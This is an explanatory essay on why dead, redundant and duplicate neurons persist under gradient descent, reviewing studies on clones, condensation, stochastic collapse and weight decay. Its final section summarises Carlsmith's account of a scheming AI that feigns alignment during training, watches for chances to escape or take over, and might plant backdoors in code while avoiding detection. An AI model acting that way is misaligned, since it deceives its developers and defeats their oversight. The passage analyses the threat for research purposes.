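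In almost every experiment, doubling the width more than doubled the number of prunable or redundant units. The two exceptions were redundant units in the Inception-v3 network and prunable units in a network trained on random labels. The number of non-prunable or non-redundant units also grew with width, but more slowly. For example, if a layer grew from 100 units to 200 and its independent patterns from 60 to 80, its redundant units would rise from 40 to 120.

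These results show that wider networks use their extra units less efficiently, but they don't show that the extra units are duplicates. A dead unit counts as redundant because zero is a linear combination of anything, and a unit that rarely fires can count as redundant too. If a unit outputs 50 on one image in 10,000 and zero on the rest, its variance is only 0.25. In a layer with a total variance of 1,000, the 5% allowance could cover 200 such units, each responding to different images. The test for prunability is also quite loose, since it allows pruning to change one label in five.

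Changing only the variance of the starting weights affected which type of unit increased in number faster. Weight decay and other standard methods against overfitting had only modest effects. In networks that had memorised random labels, the number of redundant units also grew faster than the network size, so this growth doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

### Groups of neurons that carry the same signal

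*Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that redundancy can be useful. The researchers took wide image classifiers that made no errors on their training data and set all but a random group of neurons in the last hidden layer to zero, without retraining the network afterwards.

Above a certain size, almost any random group of neurons from the layer was enough to classify the training images nearly perfectly. Doimo and colleagues call such a group a clone. A clone carries the same information as the whole layer, but none of its neurons has to match any neuron outside it, so the name is slightly misleading.

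| Task | Neurons in the layer | Smallest clone | Clones that fit in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |

They also used each group to predict the activations of the whole layer with a linear formula. Once a group was large enough to be a clone, the predictions were almost perfect. The small remaining errors were nearly uncorrelated between neurons, like independent noise.

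One clone was enough for the training images, but more neurons still improved accuracy on new images. Doimo and colleagues compared each group's test error with that of an ensemble of 20 full networks. The gap shrank in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons in the group. Removing a random half of the layer would therefore make the gap about 41% larger but leave training accuracy almost unchanged, so the removed neurons would look unnecessary if judged by training accuracy alone.

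Clones formed only under certain conditions. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the full layer reached zero training error after about 160 passes through the data, and the larger groups did so about 20 passes later. Test error improved slightly during those last passes. Without weight decay, the errors remained correlated and the groups didn't become clones. Casper and colleagues found that redundancy grows without weight decay. The two results are compatible because being a linear combination of other units is a weaker condition than belonging to groups with independent noise.

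### When is a copy useful?

A network can benefit from copies because averaging reduces noise. Suppose m neurons carry the same signal, each with noise of variance σ², and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. The noise in their average has variance

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Averaging five copies cuts the variance to a fifth if their noise is independent (ρ = 0), but doesn't reduce it at all if the copies are exact (ρ = 1). So when averaging is the only benefit, an exact duplicate adds nothing and a network can merge it without loss, but merging a noisy copy gives up some of the noise reduction.

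High correlation doesn't prove that a copy is useless either. If several neurons carry the same signal with a variance of 1, and each adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, any two of them have a correlation of 0.8, which is high enough for Singh and Sajjad to count them as redundant. But averaging five of them cuts the noise variance from 0.25 to 0.05. Each further copy helps less, and removing one of the five raises the standard deviation of the noise by only about 12%, so deleting one neuron at a time could easily fail to reveal the benefit.

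It is less certain that averaging explains why wide networks do well. Doimo and colleagues present it as a possible mechanism, and the 1/√w pattern fits. But they also cite earlier work in which test error fell with width in networks trained without weight decay, so clones may not be the only reason width helps.

There is also reason to doubt that whole layers of language models split into clones. The widest ImageNet classifier that Doimo and colleagues trained, with 8,192 neurons in its last hidden layer, had no clones, and half of that layer couldn't reproduce the rest. It still got about 8% of its training images wrong, and language models don't predict their training text perfectly either. Averaging might still happen on a smaller scale, among a few neurons that detect the same common feature, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest for GPT-2.

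Most of the copies that researchers have found are therefore poor examples of wasted capacity. A near-duplicate that responds to a different spelling of a word, or helps to average out errors, still has a small effect on the output. Only exact duplicates, and neurons whose activity other neurons reproduce exactly, are idle capacity.

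## Why do duplicate neurons form and stay alike?

Two neurons with identical incoming and outgoing weights get the same gradient from every training example, so gradient descent keeps them identical. Neurons can become alike if they start with very small weights, if the task needs fewer features than the layer has neurons, or if weight decay or gradient noise shrinks the differences between them. Noise that affects each neuron separately can make identical neurons diverge, and in some networks rounding errors are enough.

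### Why exact copies get equal updates

Identical neurons stay identical because they get the same gradients, as the formulas from the discussion of dead neurons show. In a network with one hidden layer, neuron i's outgoing weight aᵢ gets a gradient of δ · h(zᵢ), and its incoming weights get δ · aᵢ · h′(zᵢ) · x. The factor δ depends only on the network's output, so it is the same for every neuron. Two neurons with the same incoming weights and bias have the same pre-activation zᵢ, so their outgoing weights get the same gradient. If their outgoing weights are also equal, their incoming weights and biases get the same gradient too. The neurons are therefore still identical after the update, and the same argument applies to every later update.

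Suppose two ReLU neurons each have an incoming weight of 1, an outgoing weight of 0.5 and no bias. With an input of 1, the network outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is δ = 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient is then −1 for each outgoing weight and −0.5 for each incoming weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, both neurons move to an incoming weight of 1.05 and an outgoing weight of 0.6. The output rises to 2 × 1.05 × 0.6 = 1.26, which is closer to the target, but the two neurons still have identical weights.

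Unlike dead neurons, which get no gradient, duplicates keep learning but stay identical. This is true for any data, batch size or learning rate. It is also true for momentum and Adam if the two neurons' running averages start out equal, and for weight decay, which shrinks equal weights equally.

Two neurons with equal activations can still become different if their outgoing weights differ. If the outgoing weights were 0.7 and 0.3, the output would still be 1, but the incoming weights would move to 1.07 and 1.03.

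### Proportional ReLU neurons

A similar result holds for two ReLU neurons if the second neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all c times the first's, for some positive c. The second neuron's activation is then c times the first's, so the gradients for its outgoing weights are c times as large. Its outgoing weights are also c times as large, so the gradients for its incoming weights are too. Plain gradient descent therefore preserves the ratio between the two neurons' weights.

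For example, suppose the first neuron again has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the second has weights of 2 and 1. The output is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, which is 0.5 above the target. After one step, the first neuron's weights are 0.975 and 0.45, and the second's are 1.95 and 0.9.

Neurons with proportional activations don't always stay proportional during training. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights (1, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and another has incoming weights (2, 0) and an outgoing weight of 0.25. Both contribute the same amount to the output. But a gradient step on the input (1, 1) with δ = −1 changes their incoming weights to (1.05, 0.05) and (2.025, 0.025), which no longer point in the same direction.

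Adam also breaks proportionality, because the size of its steps depends little on the size of the gradient. For example, if two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0.5) and (2, 1) and Adam adds 0.1 to each weight, the results, (1.1, 0.6) and (2.1, 1.1), are no longer proportional. Exact copies therefore stay identical under Adam, but neurons that are only proportional usually don't stay proportional.

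### How small initial weights align neurons

If all the weights start out tiny, the network's output is close to zero, so its error on each example barely depends on what any neuron does. With half the squared error as the loss, δ is about −y, where y is the target. The average change in a ReLU neuron's incoming weights is then about

η · aᵢ · v

where v is the average of y · x over the training data, with examples on which the neuron is silent counting as zero. Neurons that fire on the same examples have the same v. If their outgoing weights are positive, their incoming weights all move in the direction of v, and if these weights are negative, they move in the opposite direction.

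When the initial weights are small, this shared movement soon outweighs them. Suppose two neurons start with incoming weights (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), and each then gains (0.5, 0.5). The angle between the two weight vectors falls from 90° to about 1°. If they had started at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same movement would have left them 53° apart.

This early alignment is called condensation. It tends to produce several groups of neurons instead of one, because neurons that fire on different examples have different values of v. *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) with showing that small initial weights can align ReLU neurons in this way.

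### Simple tasks and weight decay

Neurons can also become more alike later in training because the task doesn't require them to learn different things. Zhao and colleagues trained two ReLU neurons without biases to compute max(0, x₁), which a single neuron can do perfectly. Both neurons' weight vectors turned towards the x₁ direction, and the angle between them shrank.

Weight decay made the angle shrink much faster. The angle shrinks in proportion to 1/T without weight decay and to e^(−λT) with a decay of λ, where T is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At λ = 0.05, the factor e^(−λT) is about 0.007 at T = 100 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 400.

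Weight decay aligns neurons because, when they point in different directions, part of their weights doesn't contribute to the slope the task needs. If two neurons each point 30° away from the needed direction, their combined strength has to be about 15% higher to produce the same slope along it, so turning them towards it lowers the penalty. Once they are aligned, two ReLU neurons at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength, so replacing the pair with a single neuron wouldn't lower it further.

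More generally, let d be half the difference between two neurons' weights in some direction. Swapping the neurons turns d into −d and leaves the loss unchanged, so the slope of the loss at d = 0 must be zero. For small d, one step of gradient descent with weight decay gives

d ← d − η(c + λ)d

where c is the curvature of the loss at d = 0. If c is negative, the loss falls as the neurons separate. They will still converge if λ is larger than −c, meaning that weight decay outweighs the benefit of being different. Zhao and colleagues cite Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, for the result that weight decay can favour similar neurons.

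Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues offer another explanation in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025). They prove that if pre-activations are normally distributed, a nonlinear activation function weakens every correlation between them except those of exactly 0, 1 or −1. They argue that a layer can therefore settle only when its neurons are either unrelated or copies of one another.

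The theorem shows that exact copies can persist but doesn't explain why neurons would become copies. Under the same assumption, a correlation of 0.9 between two pre-activations falls to about 0.87 after a ReLU, so the activation function makes near-copies less alike.

Their experiments do show neurons becoming more alike during training. They trained several types of image classifier on 40 tasks in a row, each with five classes of small photographs. The share of dead or duplicate neurons rose as training accuracy fell, but normalisation layers made both kinds less common. In a separate test with a slowly changing target, wider networks had more duplicates, as one would expect if the extra neurons had nothing new to learn.

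The duplicate counts may be too high, though. Joudaki and colleagues counted two neurons as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their activations was above 0.95, without first subtracting each neuron's average activation. Two neurons that vary independently around an average of 10, each with a variance of 1, have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and would count as duplicates.

### The critical points that copying creates

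Copying a neuron can create places where gradient descent stops or slows down. Suppose a small network is at a critical point, where the gradient is zero, and one of its neurons is split in two. Both copies keep the original's incoming weights, and its outgoing weight a is divided into μa and (1 − μ)a. The network computes the same function as before. Each outgoing weight has the same gradient as the original's, which is zero. The gradients for the incoming weights are μ and 1 − μ times the original's, so they are zero too.

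The larger network is therefore at a critical point for every value of μ. If a = 1, the two outgoing weights could be 0.5 and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.3, or 1.4 and −0.4. Gradient descent that starts exactly at one of these points stays there, even if the larger network could reach a lower loss with two different neurons.

Zhao and colleagues credit *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek et al., 2021) with showing that duplication creates whole subspaces of critical points. Joudaki and colleagues describe *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 2000) as foundational work on how such points slow learning. Gradients are small near a critical point, so the loss can stay almost flat for a long time before the neurons separate.

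### How gradient noise can pull neurons together

Noise from training on small batches can make similar neurons more alike. The gradient on a small batch differs randomly from the average gradient, but exact copies get the same gradient on every batch, so this noise doesn't separate them. For near-copies, the noise in the difference between them is roughly proportional to how different they already are, so it multiplies that difference by a random factor.

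Suppose each step multiplies the difference by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average difference grows by 5% per step. But one step of each kind multiplies the difference by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 steps of each kind, the difference has shrunk to about 0.5% of its original size. The average still grows because the difference becomes very large in a few unusual runs.

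Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, call this process stochastic collapse and derive a condition for it. When the weights can differ in only one direction, noise draws them together if

c + v/2 > 0

where c is the curvature of the loss at the point where the neurons are identical, and v measures how strongly the noise grows with the difference between them. If c = −0.1, the average gradient separates the neurons, but they still converge when v is above 0.2. Since v is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, increasing the learning rate fivefold could raise v from 0.05 to 0.25 and turn separation into collapse.

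Neurons in a real network can differ in many directions, and noise might draw them together in only some of these. For this case, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition, which has to hold in every direction. They also model training as a continuous process, which only approximates SGD's separate steps. They credit Ziyin and colleagues with the earlier observation that SGD can converge to a saddle point or a local maximum of the loss.

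Noise can pull a single neuron towards zero in the same way. A neuron gets no gradient from any example if all its weights are zero and its activation function passes through zero, as ReLU, GELU and SiLU do. Near zero, the noise shrinks along with the weights.

For one neuron with a single input and a smooth activation function, trained with random noise of size ζ in the labels, Chen and colleagues show that collapse occurs if

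h′(0) · ηζ²/2 > |Σxy| / Σx²

The right-hand side is the strength of the signal in the data. For a tanh neuron, h′(0) = 1. If the data follow y = 0.05x and the learning rate is 0.1, noise above 1 pulls the neuron to zero, even though a nonzero neuron would fit the data better. Noise can therefore eliminate a useful neuron when the signal is weak.

### Collapse in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU because ReLU networks have additional symmetries. They found large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights in some layers, but very little clustering in others.

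They then counted independent neurons, excluding those whose weights had almost vanished and counting each group of near-identical neurons as one. They treated two neurons as identical if the distance between their weights was within 10% of the weights' size, which for weight vectors of equal length is an angle of less than 6°. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. In VGG-16, the share of independent neurons dropped sharply where the width doubled from 256 to 512 channels, which suggests that many of the extra channels became copies or vanished.

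The learning-rate result fits the theory, but changes in batch size had complicated effects. According to the condition above, halving the batch size should increase the noise as much as doubling the learning rate. That pattern didn't appear clearly, so noise may not be the only cause. A higher learning rate also moves the weights further in the same number of steps, which gives other processes more opportunity to align neurons.

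Chen and colleagues also varied how long they trained at a learning rate of 0.1 before lowering it to 0.01. Longer training at the high rate left fewer independent neurons and led to higher accuracy after the rate was lowered, even though accuracy had already levelled off at the high rate. They argue that collapse improves accuracy by removing weak patterns that are mostly noise. They show this can happen in a simplified linear network, but the image experiments show only that collapse and better accuracy occur together.

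Collapsed neurons can stay alike even after the learning rate falls and the noise no longer draws them together. The closer they are, the longer they take to separate. If the difference between two neurons grows by 0.1% per step, it takes about 6,900 steps to increase a thousandfold and twice as long to increase a millionfold.

By contrast, Gurnee and colleagues found very few neurons with matching weights in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues expect much of their theory to apply to transformers, but they tested only image classifiers trained with SGD. Language models are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, which change the noise as well as the updates.

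### A weaker condition for staying alike

Joudaki and colleagues show that neurons can keep identical activations without identical weights. They describe frozen units and cloned units as traps for gradient descent. Frozen units are stuck on a flat part of their activation function, as dead ReLU neurons are, while cloned units have identical activations and get identical error signals. A frozen unit can recover if its inputs change enough, but exact clones stay clones whatever the data or task.

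In earlier work, including that of Chen and colleagues, clones had to have equal weights. Joudaki and colleagues require only that certain sums of weights are equal. Suppose neurons P and Q are clones, and both feed into R and S in the next layer, which are also clones. The weights between them could be:

| | To R | To S |
|---|---|---|
| From P | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| From Q | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Both columns add up to 0.6. If P and Q each have an activation of 2, R and S each receive 1.2, so they stay alike. Both rows also add up to 0.6, so P and Q get the same error signal from R and S. The gradient for each weight is the activation at one end times the error signal at the other, so it is the same for all four. If a step adds 0.05 to each weight, every row and column adds up to 0.7, and both pairs stay alike.

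The weaker condition matters only between two layers that both contain clones. An input or output without a copy connects to each clone through a single weight, so those weights must still be equal.

Ordinary weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so equal sums stay equal, although Joudaki and colleagues say that weight decay could break some of these symmetries. An L2 penalty under Adam can break the weaker condition, because Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately and the penalty adds more to the gradient of a 0.5 weight than to that of a 0.1 weight.

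### Separating copies with noise or dropout

To test whether cloned neurons stay alike, Joudaki and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data and then doubled its width by copying every hidden neuron. They adjusted the weights so that each copy had the same activation as the original, and trained the wider network for another 500 passes. With SGD or Adam, the clones remained copies and the wider network behaved like the narrower one. Normalisation layers didn't separate them either.

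Adding random noise to the gradients separated the clones in a simple fully connected network, and one noisy step was enough to start the separation. Joudaki and colleagues describe noise of 0.01, relative to the size of the gradient, as small. But in their formula, the noise in each weight is 0.01 times the length of the whole gradient, so in a network with a million weights, the total noise would be about ten times as long as the gradient. In vision transformers, a small amount of noise separated the clones only slightly.

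Dropout can separate copies because it turns off neurons at random, so one copy can be active while the other is off. In the first example above, suppose dropout removes the second neuron for one step, without rescaling the first. The output falls to 0.5, so δ = −1.5, and the first neuron's incoming weight becomes 1.075 and its outgoing weight becomes 0.65. The second neuron's weights stay at 1 and 0.5, so the two are no longer copies.

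Dropout can make duplicate neurons differ only if it acts on the neurons themselves. GPT-2 applies dropout to the output of the feed-forward layer, where it blocks the same parts of both copies' contributions and leaves their gradients equal.

Some duplicate neurons separate with even less intervention. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) trained an image classifier called ConstNet on CIFAR-10, starting with all the features in each layer identical.

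| Starting weights | Source of randomness during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary GPU calculations | 95.40% |
| Almost all zero | Ordinary GPU calculations | 95.37% |
| Almost all zero | 1% dropout | 95.46% |
| Almost all zero | None, deterministic calculations | 24.79% |

GPU calculations can be random because the order in which a GPU adds numbers can vary, and rounding makes the order matter. In single precision, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 or 1, depending on which two numbers the GPU combines first. In ConstNet, such differences grew until the features were distinct. Joudaki and colleagues ran their experiments in a deterministic mode, which may be why their clones stayed together without added noise.

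ConstNet's copies were very unstable, but rounding errors didn't always separate them quickly. On some hardware, accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing, for a random number of passes before it began to rise. The network also failed to train at high learning rates that worked for a randomly initialised version. We would expect this from stochastic collapse, although high learning rates can make training fail for other reasons.

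Differences between copies also have to survive as they pass through the network. Blumenfeld and colleagues built a second network in which some layers initially averaged all their inputs, which almost cancels small differences. Accuracy was 94.1% when none of the 13 layers they varied did this, and 29.8% when all 13 did.

### When small batches fail to separate near-copies

Near-copies usually get slightly different gradients, but Zhao and colleagues found a case in which training often fails to separate them even though the average gradient does. They first trained their two neurons to compute max(0, x₁), then switched the target to the input's distance from the origin. This task needs neurons that point in opposite directions. With inputs spread evenly over a disc, two neurons pointing in the same direction can't bring the error below 0.59. Gradient flow, which follows the average gradient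 continuously, separates the neurons and reduces the error to about 0.19.

A ReLU neuron without a bias fires on half of the disc. If the angle between two such neurons is δ (not the derivative used above), only one of them fires on a fraction δ/π of inputs, or about one input in 3,100 when the angle is 0.001 radians. On all other inputs, both neurons fire or both are silent, and the updates don't separate them. Weight decay then makes the angle even smaller.

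The average gradient separates the two neurons only because of the rare inputs on which they disagree. Near the point where the neurons are identical, it makes the angle between them grow at a rate of about 0.59. Without those inputs, the angle would shrink at a rate of 0.05, the weight decay that Zhao and colleagues used. SGD may not draw any of those inputs before they become too rare to matter.

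Whether it does depends on the ratio

Γ = bδ/η

where b is the batch size and η is the learning rate. Each step has about bδ/π chances to include an input on which the neurons disagree, and the angle falls by a fraction ηλ per step. Adding up over all future steps gives an expected total of Γ/(πλ) such inputs. With a batch size of 16, an angle of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.01, Γ is 0.16 and the expected total is about one. If one such input were always enough to separate the neurons, the probability of success would be about 64%. In simulations with these settings, 63% of runs succeeded.

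Larger batches help separate the neurons because training uses more inputs before the angle shrinks. At the same angle and learning rate, raising the batch size from 1 to 64 increased the success rate from 8% to 94%. A smaller learning rate helps for the same reason. Training for longer doesn't help, because the inputs that could separate the neurons keep getting rarer.

Zhao and colleagues also tested how the length of training on the first task affects success on the second. They used 64 random initialisations, a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001. The table shows the number of runs in which the error on the second task fell to 0.4.

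| Training time on the first task | SGD | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 64 |
| 100 | 64 | 64 |
| 200 | 59 | 64 |
| 300 | 20 | 64 |
| 400 | 7 | 64 |

Time is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Both methods started the second task from the same weights, so only the batches can explain the difference. All seven successes in the last row began with pairs of neurons that pointed in nearly opposite directions. By the end of the first task, one neuron in each pair was so weak that its direction had barely changed.

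Both weight decay and a lack of independent noise keep the neurons together. In another set of runs that started from an angle of 0.00001, only 4% succeeded. Turning off weight decay for the second task raised the success rate to 98%. Keeping weight decay but adding separate random noise to each neuron, with a standard deviation of one millionth per weight at each step, raised it to 100%. Adding the same noise to both neurons raised it only to 10%.

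### How far the two-neuron result applies

This failure occurs only when the neurons are extremely similar. With a batch size of 16, a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.05, the expected number of useful inputs falls below one only when the angle between them is under about 0.00001 radians. Two neurons that Chen and colleagues would count as identical could be 10,000 times further apart than that. So most of the near-duplicates that researchers find in trained networks probably aren't stuck for this reason.

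Rounding might also make such a trap less common in practice. Zhao and colleagues ran these simulations in double precision. In single precision, rounding a weight of about 0.7 introduces an error of roughly 0.00000002 at each step. Adding separate noise of half that size raised the success rate from 4% to 23%. However, rounding could also make two neurons exactly equal, after which only another source of randomness could separate them.

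In a wider network, a pair of near-copies may not matter, because other neurons can learn the new task. Zhao and colleagues leave open how often near-copies would limit learning there, and what happens with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU. These functions have no sharp boundary between firing and not firing, so even inputs well away from zero can affect two slightly different neurons differently.

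## Is gradient descent indifferent to idle capacity?

Gradient descent is indifferent to some kinds of idle capacity. It doesn't remove dead neurons or put them to use, and it doesn't merge exact copies. We can't generalize from these cases to all useless computation, because an active computation usually affects the network's output at least slightly, and gradient descent can then change it.

The argument for a broader indifference to waste has four premises and a conclusion:

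1. The usual training loss doesn't depend on how many parameters or how much computation a network uses.
2. A dense layer, which uses all its weights on every input, costs the same to run whether or not a neuron fires.
3. A neuron with no effect on the output gets no gradient from the loss.
4. Such neurons persist in trained networks.
5. Therefore, gradient descent does not select against waste.

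### Does training favour smaller networks?

The usual loss for a language model depends only on the probabilities it gives to the correct next tokens. Two networks that give the same probabilities on every example therefore have the same loss, even if one has twice as many neurons.

Most training also involves weight decay and gradient noise, which can both leave a network with fewer independent neurons, but they are poor at separating wasted neurons from useful ones. Weight decay penalises large weights, not the number of neurons, so two ReLU neurons at half strength incur the same penalty as one at full strength. Noise draws neurons together only under certain conditions. Both processes can also eliminate a neuron that would have lowered the loss.

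Wasted computation can also raise the loss indirectly. A network has a fixed number of neurons, so a neuron that does something useless isn't available for anything else. Gradient descent responds to this lost capacity only if a small change in the neuron's weights would lower the loss, and for a dead neuron no small change would.

The gradient would be the same even if every firing used extra electricity, because the loss doesn't include electricity. In practice, a dense layer takes the same amount of computation whether or not its neurons fire, unless the software skips zeros. Running costs do influence developers, who choose the width of the layers and sometimes prune a network after training.

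### A neuron with no effect can still get a gradient

A dead ReLU neuron gets no gradient from the loss, but some other neurons that don't affect the output do. Take two neurons with an incoming weight of 1 and outgoing weights of 0.7 and −0.7. On an input of 1 they cancel, so deleting both would change nothing. Suppose the rest of the network outputs 0 and the target is 1, so the error δ (output minus target) is −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step changes the outgoing weights to 0.8 and −0.6 and the incoming weights to 1.07 and 0.93. Together the neurons now contribute about 0.30, which brings the output closer to the target.

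Gradient descent is indifferent to some idle capacity, but not all of it. A neuron gets no gradient if no tiny change in its weights would alter the loss on any training example. This is true of dead ReLU neurons, but not of every neuron that a network could do without.

### Do idle neurons persist?

Dead neurons persist in some networks. Hardly any dead neurons in ResNet-18 revived under Adam, and in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, most neurons never activated in Voita and colleagues' sample. But Singh and Sajjad found almost no dead neurons in the Llama, Mistral and Qwen layers they checked. An argument based on dead neurons therefore applies much better to some models than to others.

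Some neurons that look idle are useful. A silent neuron in OPT may detect a pattern too rare to appear in the sample, and imperfect copies of a neuron can make a network more accurate because their errors average out. The presence of such neurons after training isn't evidence that gradient descent is indifferent to idle capacity.

Developers also try to avoid dead neurons. Dewulf and colleagues designed an optimizer partly for this purpose, and the researchers from Sakana AI and NVIDIA tested two ways to stop an activation penalty from killing neurons. Low counts of dead neurons in some recent models may partly reflect such choices. If so, developers are reducing waste by choosing between whole designs, while training still determines what happens to individual neurons. A low count therefore doesn't show that gradient descent itself recycles idle neurons.

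### Three meanings of "does not select against waste"

The claim that gradient descent is indifferent to idle capacity could mean that it doesn't remove idle neurons, that it doesn't put them to use even when they could lower the loss, or that it leaves in place computation that is active but useless. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The chain rule gives very strong evidence that the loss gradient doesn't delete dead neurons. Weight decay, however, effectively deletes them by shrinking their weights towards zero. The neurons still take up memory, but they become easy to remove. After Adam and an L2 penalty had almost switched off some of the filters in one image classifier, Mehta and colleagues removed those filters, which held most of its convolutional weights, without increasing the error.

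It is harder to show that gradient descent fails to recruit neurons that could have lowered the loss, because this requires finding out what those neurons could have done. The clearest case is the two-neuron network that Zhao and colleagues studied. SGD often failed to separate nearly identical neurons in it, even though two different neurons would have given a much lower error. Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents are a more realistic example. Resetting the agents' dormant neurons improved their scores, but the resets changed other things too.

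Leaving neurons idle doesn't always make a model noticeably worse. In the language model that Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained with an activation penalty, reviving almost a third of the neurons barely changed the loss.

A dead neuron persists because it never activates, so its gradient is zero. Exact copies stay identical because their gradients are equal. Neither reason generally applies to useless computation in active neurons, so these results don't show that gradient descent leaves such computation in place. If the computation makes the output slightly worse, the loss gradient pushes the weights toward reducing it.

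Duplicate neurons show that gradient descent can keep redundant computation, since both copies are active and one could do the work of both. They come closer to being evidence that gradient descent tolerates idle capacity, but each copy still contributes to the right answer, so neither is doing work that serves no purpose.

Neurons that were useful only earlier in training would be better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some of GPT-2's near-duplicates might be neurons of this kind, but they didn't test this. A direct test would train a network on a main task and a side task, drop the side task from the loss, and measure how long the network kept computing it. Repeating this with and without weight decay would show whether the loss gradient alone removes the unneeded computation.

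### Four test cases

The table shows what happens to four kinds of neuron or computation under ordinary training.

| Case | Loss gradient | Weight decay | Noise from small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ReLU neuron | Zero | Shrinks its weights | No direct effect |
| Rarely firing neuron that does slight harm | Weakens it or stops it from firing | Weakens it further | Affects when, or whether, the correction happens |
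| Two exact copies | Changes both equally | Shrinks both equally | Changes both equally |
| Active computation with an unused result | Can bring the result into use, but doesn't act on the earlier steps | Shrinks any weights that nothing else needs | Can connect the result to the output by chance |

Batch noise can't directly change a dead neuron's weights, because their gradient is zero on every training example and therefore on every batch. Noise can still change earlier layers and revive the neuron by chance.

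#### A rarely firing neuron that does slight harm

Suppose a neuron fires on one example in 100,000, with an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, and the network's output would be exactly right without it. The output is then 0.1 too high on the examples where the neuron fires. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for the outgoing weight on those examples is also 0.1. Under plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight shrinks by an average of one part in a million per step and takes about 690,000 steps to halve.

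The loss does push this neuron's outgoing weight toward zero, but an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0001 would shrink it ten times as fast. Adam would correct the weight much sooner. After the neuron has been inactive for a long time, a single gradient can move a weight by about 32 times the learning rate, whether the neuron's firing raises the loss by a lot or a little. With a learning rate of 0.001, three widely spaced firings would bring the outgoing weight close to zero.

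The gradient also lowers the neuron's bias, which may stop it from firing altogether. Gradient descent can therefore produce a dead neuron by removing a harmful computation, even though it then leaves the idle neuron in place.

None of this happens if the neuron never fires during training. A neuron that would fire once on average over the whole run has about a 37% chance of never firing, assuming firings are independent. It would then be dead throughout training but could still do harm on a later input.

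#### A pair of exact copies

Exact copies can persist even when merging them would lower the weight penalty. For example, if two tanh neurons each have an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5, their squared weights add up to 2.5. A single neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 would compute the same function, and its squared weights would add up to only 2. But weight decay shrinks both copies equally, so it never removes one and increases the other's outgoing weight to compensate.

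Duplicate neurons can lose a harmful function together. In an ordinary layer, their contributions add up, so changing either copy changes the output, and both get a gradient. Each copy would act as a backup that protects the other from change if the network used only the larger of their two results, or if one copy were enough to bring the output to a fixed maximum.

#### An active computation whose result is never used

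Suppose several neurons compute something and pass it to a final neuron with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of zero. The gradient for that outgoing weight is 2δ, where δ is the error signal at the neuron it feeds into. If δ usually has the same sign when the final neuron fires, gradient descent makes the outgoing weight nonzero, and the network starts using the result. The final neuron's incoming weights get no gradient until then, so the loss doesn't initially affect the computation.

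If the errors are unrelated to the result, the average gradient for the outgoing weight is zero, but a chance correlation in any one batch can still move the weight. Suppose it moves to 0.01. The neuron now adds an irrelevant 0.02 to the output, which raises half the squared error by an average of 0.0002. The average gradient then pushes the outgoing weight back towards zero with a strength of 0.04. It also pushes an incoming weight with an input of 1 towards weaker activity, but with a strength of only 0.0002.

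Noise therefore creates some pressure against useless activity, but very little in this example. Weight decay would probably matter more. With the learning rate of 0.0003 and decay of 0.1 used earlier, weights that get no other updates halve in about 23,000 steps. If the computation passed through three such weights in sequence, in ReLU layers without biases or normalisation, its result would shrink to an eighth of its size over the same period.

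That calculation assumes that the useless computation has its own neurons. If it shares neurons with a useful computation, the gradient from the useful computation can maintain their weights, and the useless computation may last much longer. But each change to the useful computation could also disrupt the useless one.

The result can also go unused because the next neuron is dead. No gradient passes back through a dead neuron, so a computation with no other route to the output gets no gradient from the loss. In this special case, gradient descent leaves an active but useless computation in place, at least until something revives the dead neuron or weight decay shrinks the weights.

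### Would training penalise the reasoning that scheming requires?

Whether training removes useless computation matters in the debate about scheming. A scheming model would pretend to share its developers' aims during training so that it could gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training would select against such a model because of the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

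Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning. The model has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It has to keep checking for a good opportunity to escape or take over, without falling for a trap. It might also work against its developers before then, for instance by putting backdoors in code, and would need to avoid getting caught. The third kind is optional, and he expects it to increase the demands on the model substantially.

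Extra reasoning could lower the model's reward by leaving less computation for the task. Gradient descent might also favour faster solutions for some other reason. The ordinary loss doesn't include a term for computation, so reasoning that takes no resources from the task and doesn't change the output would affect neither reward nor loss.

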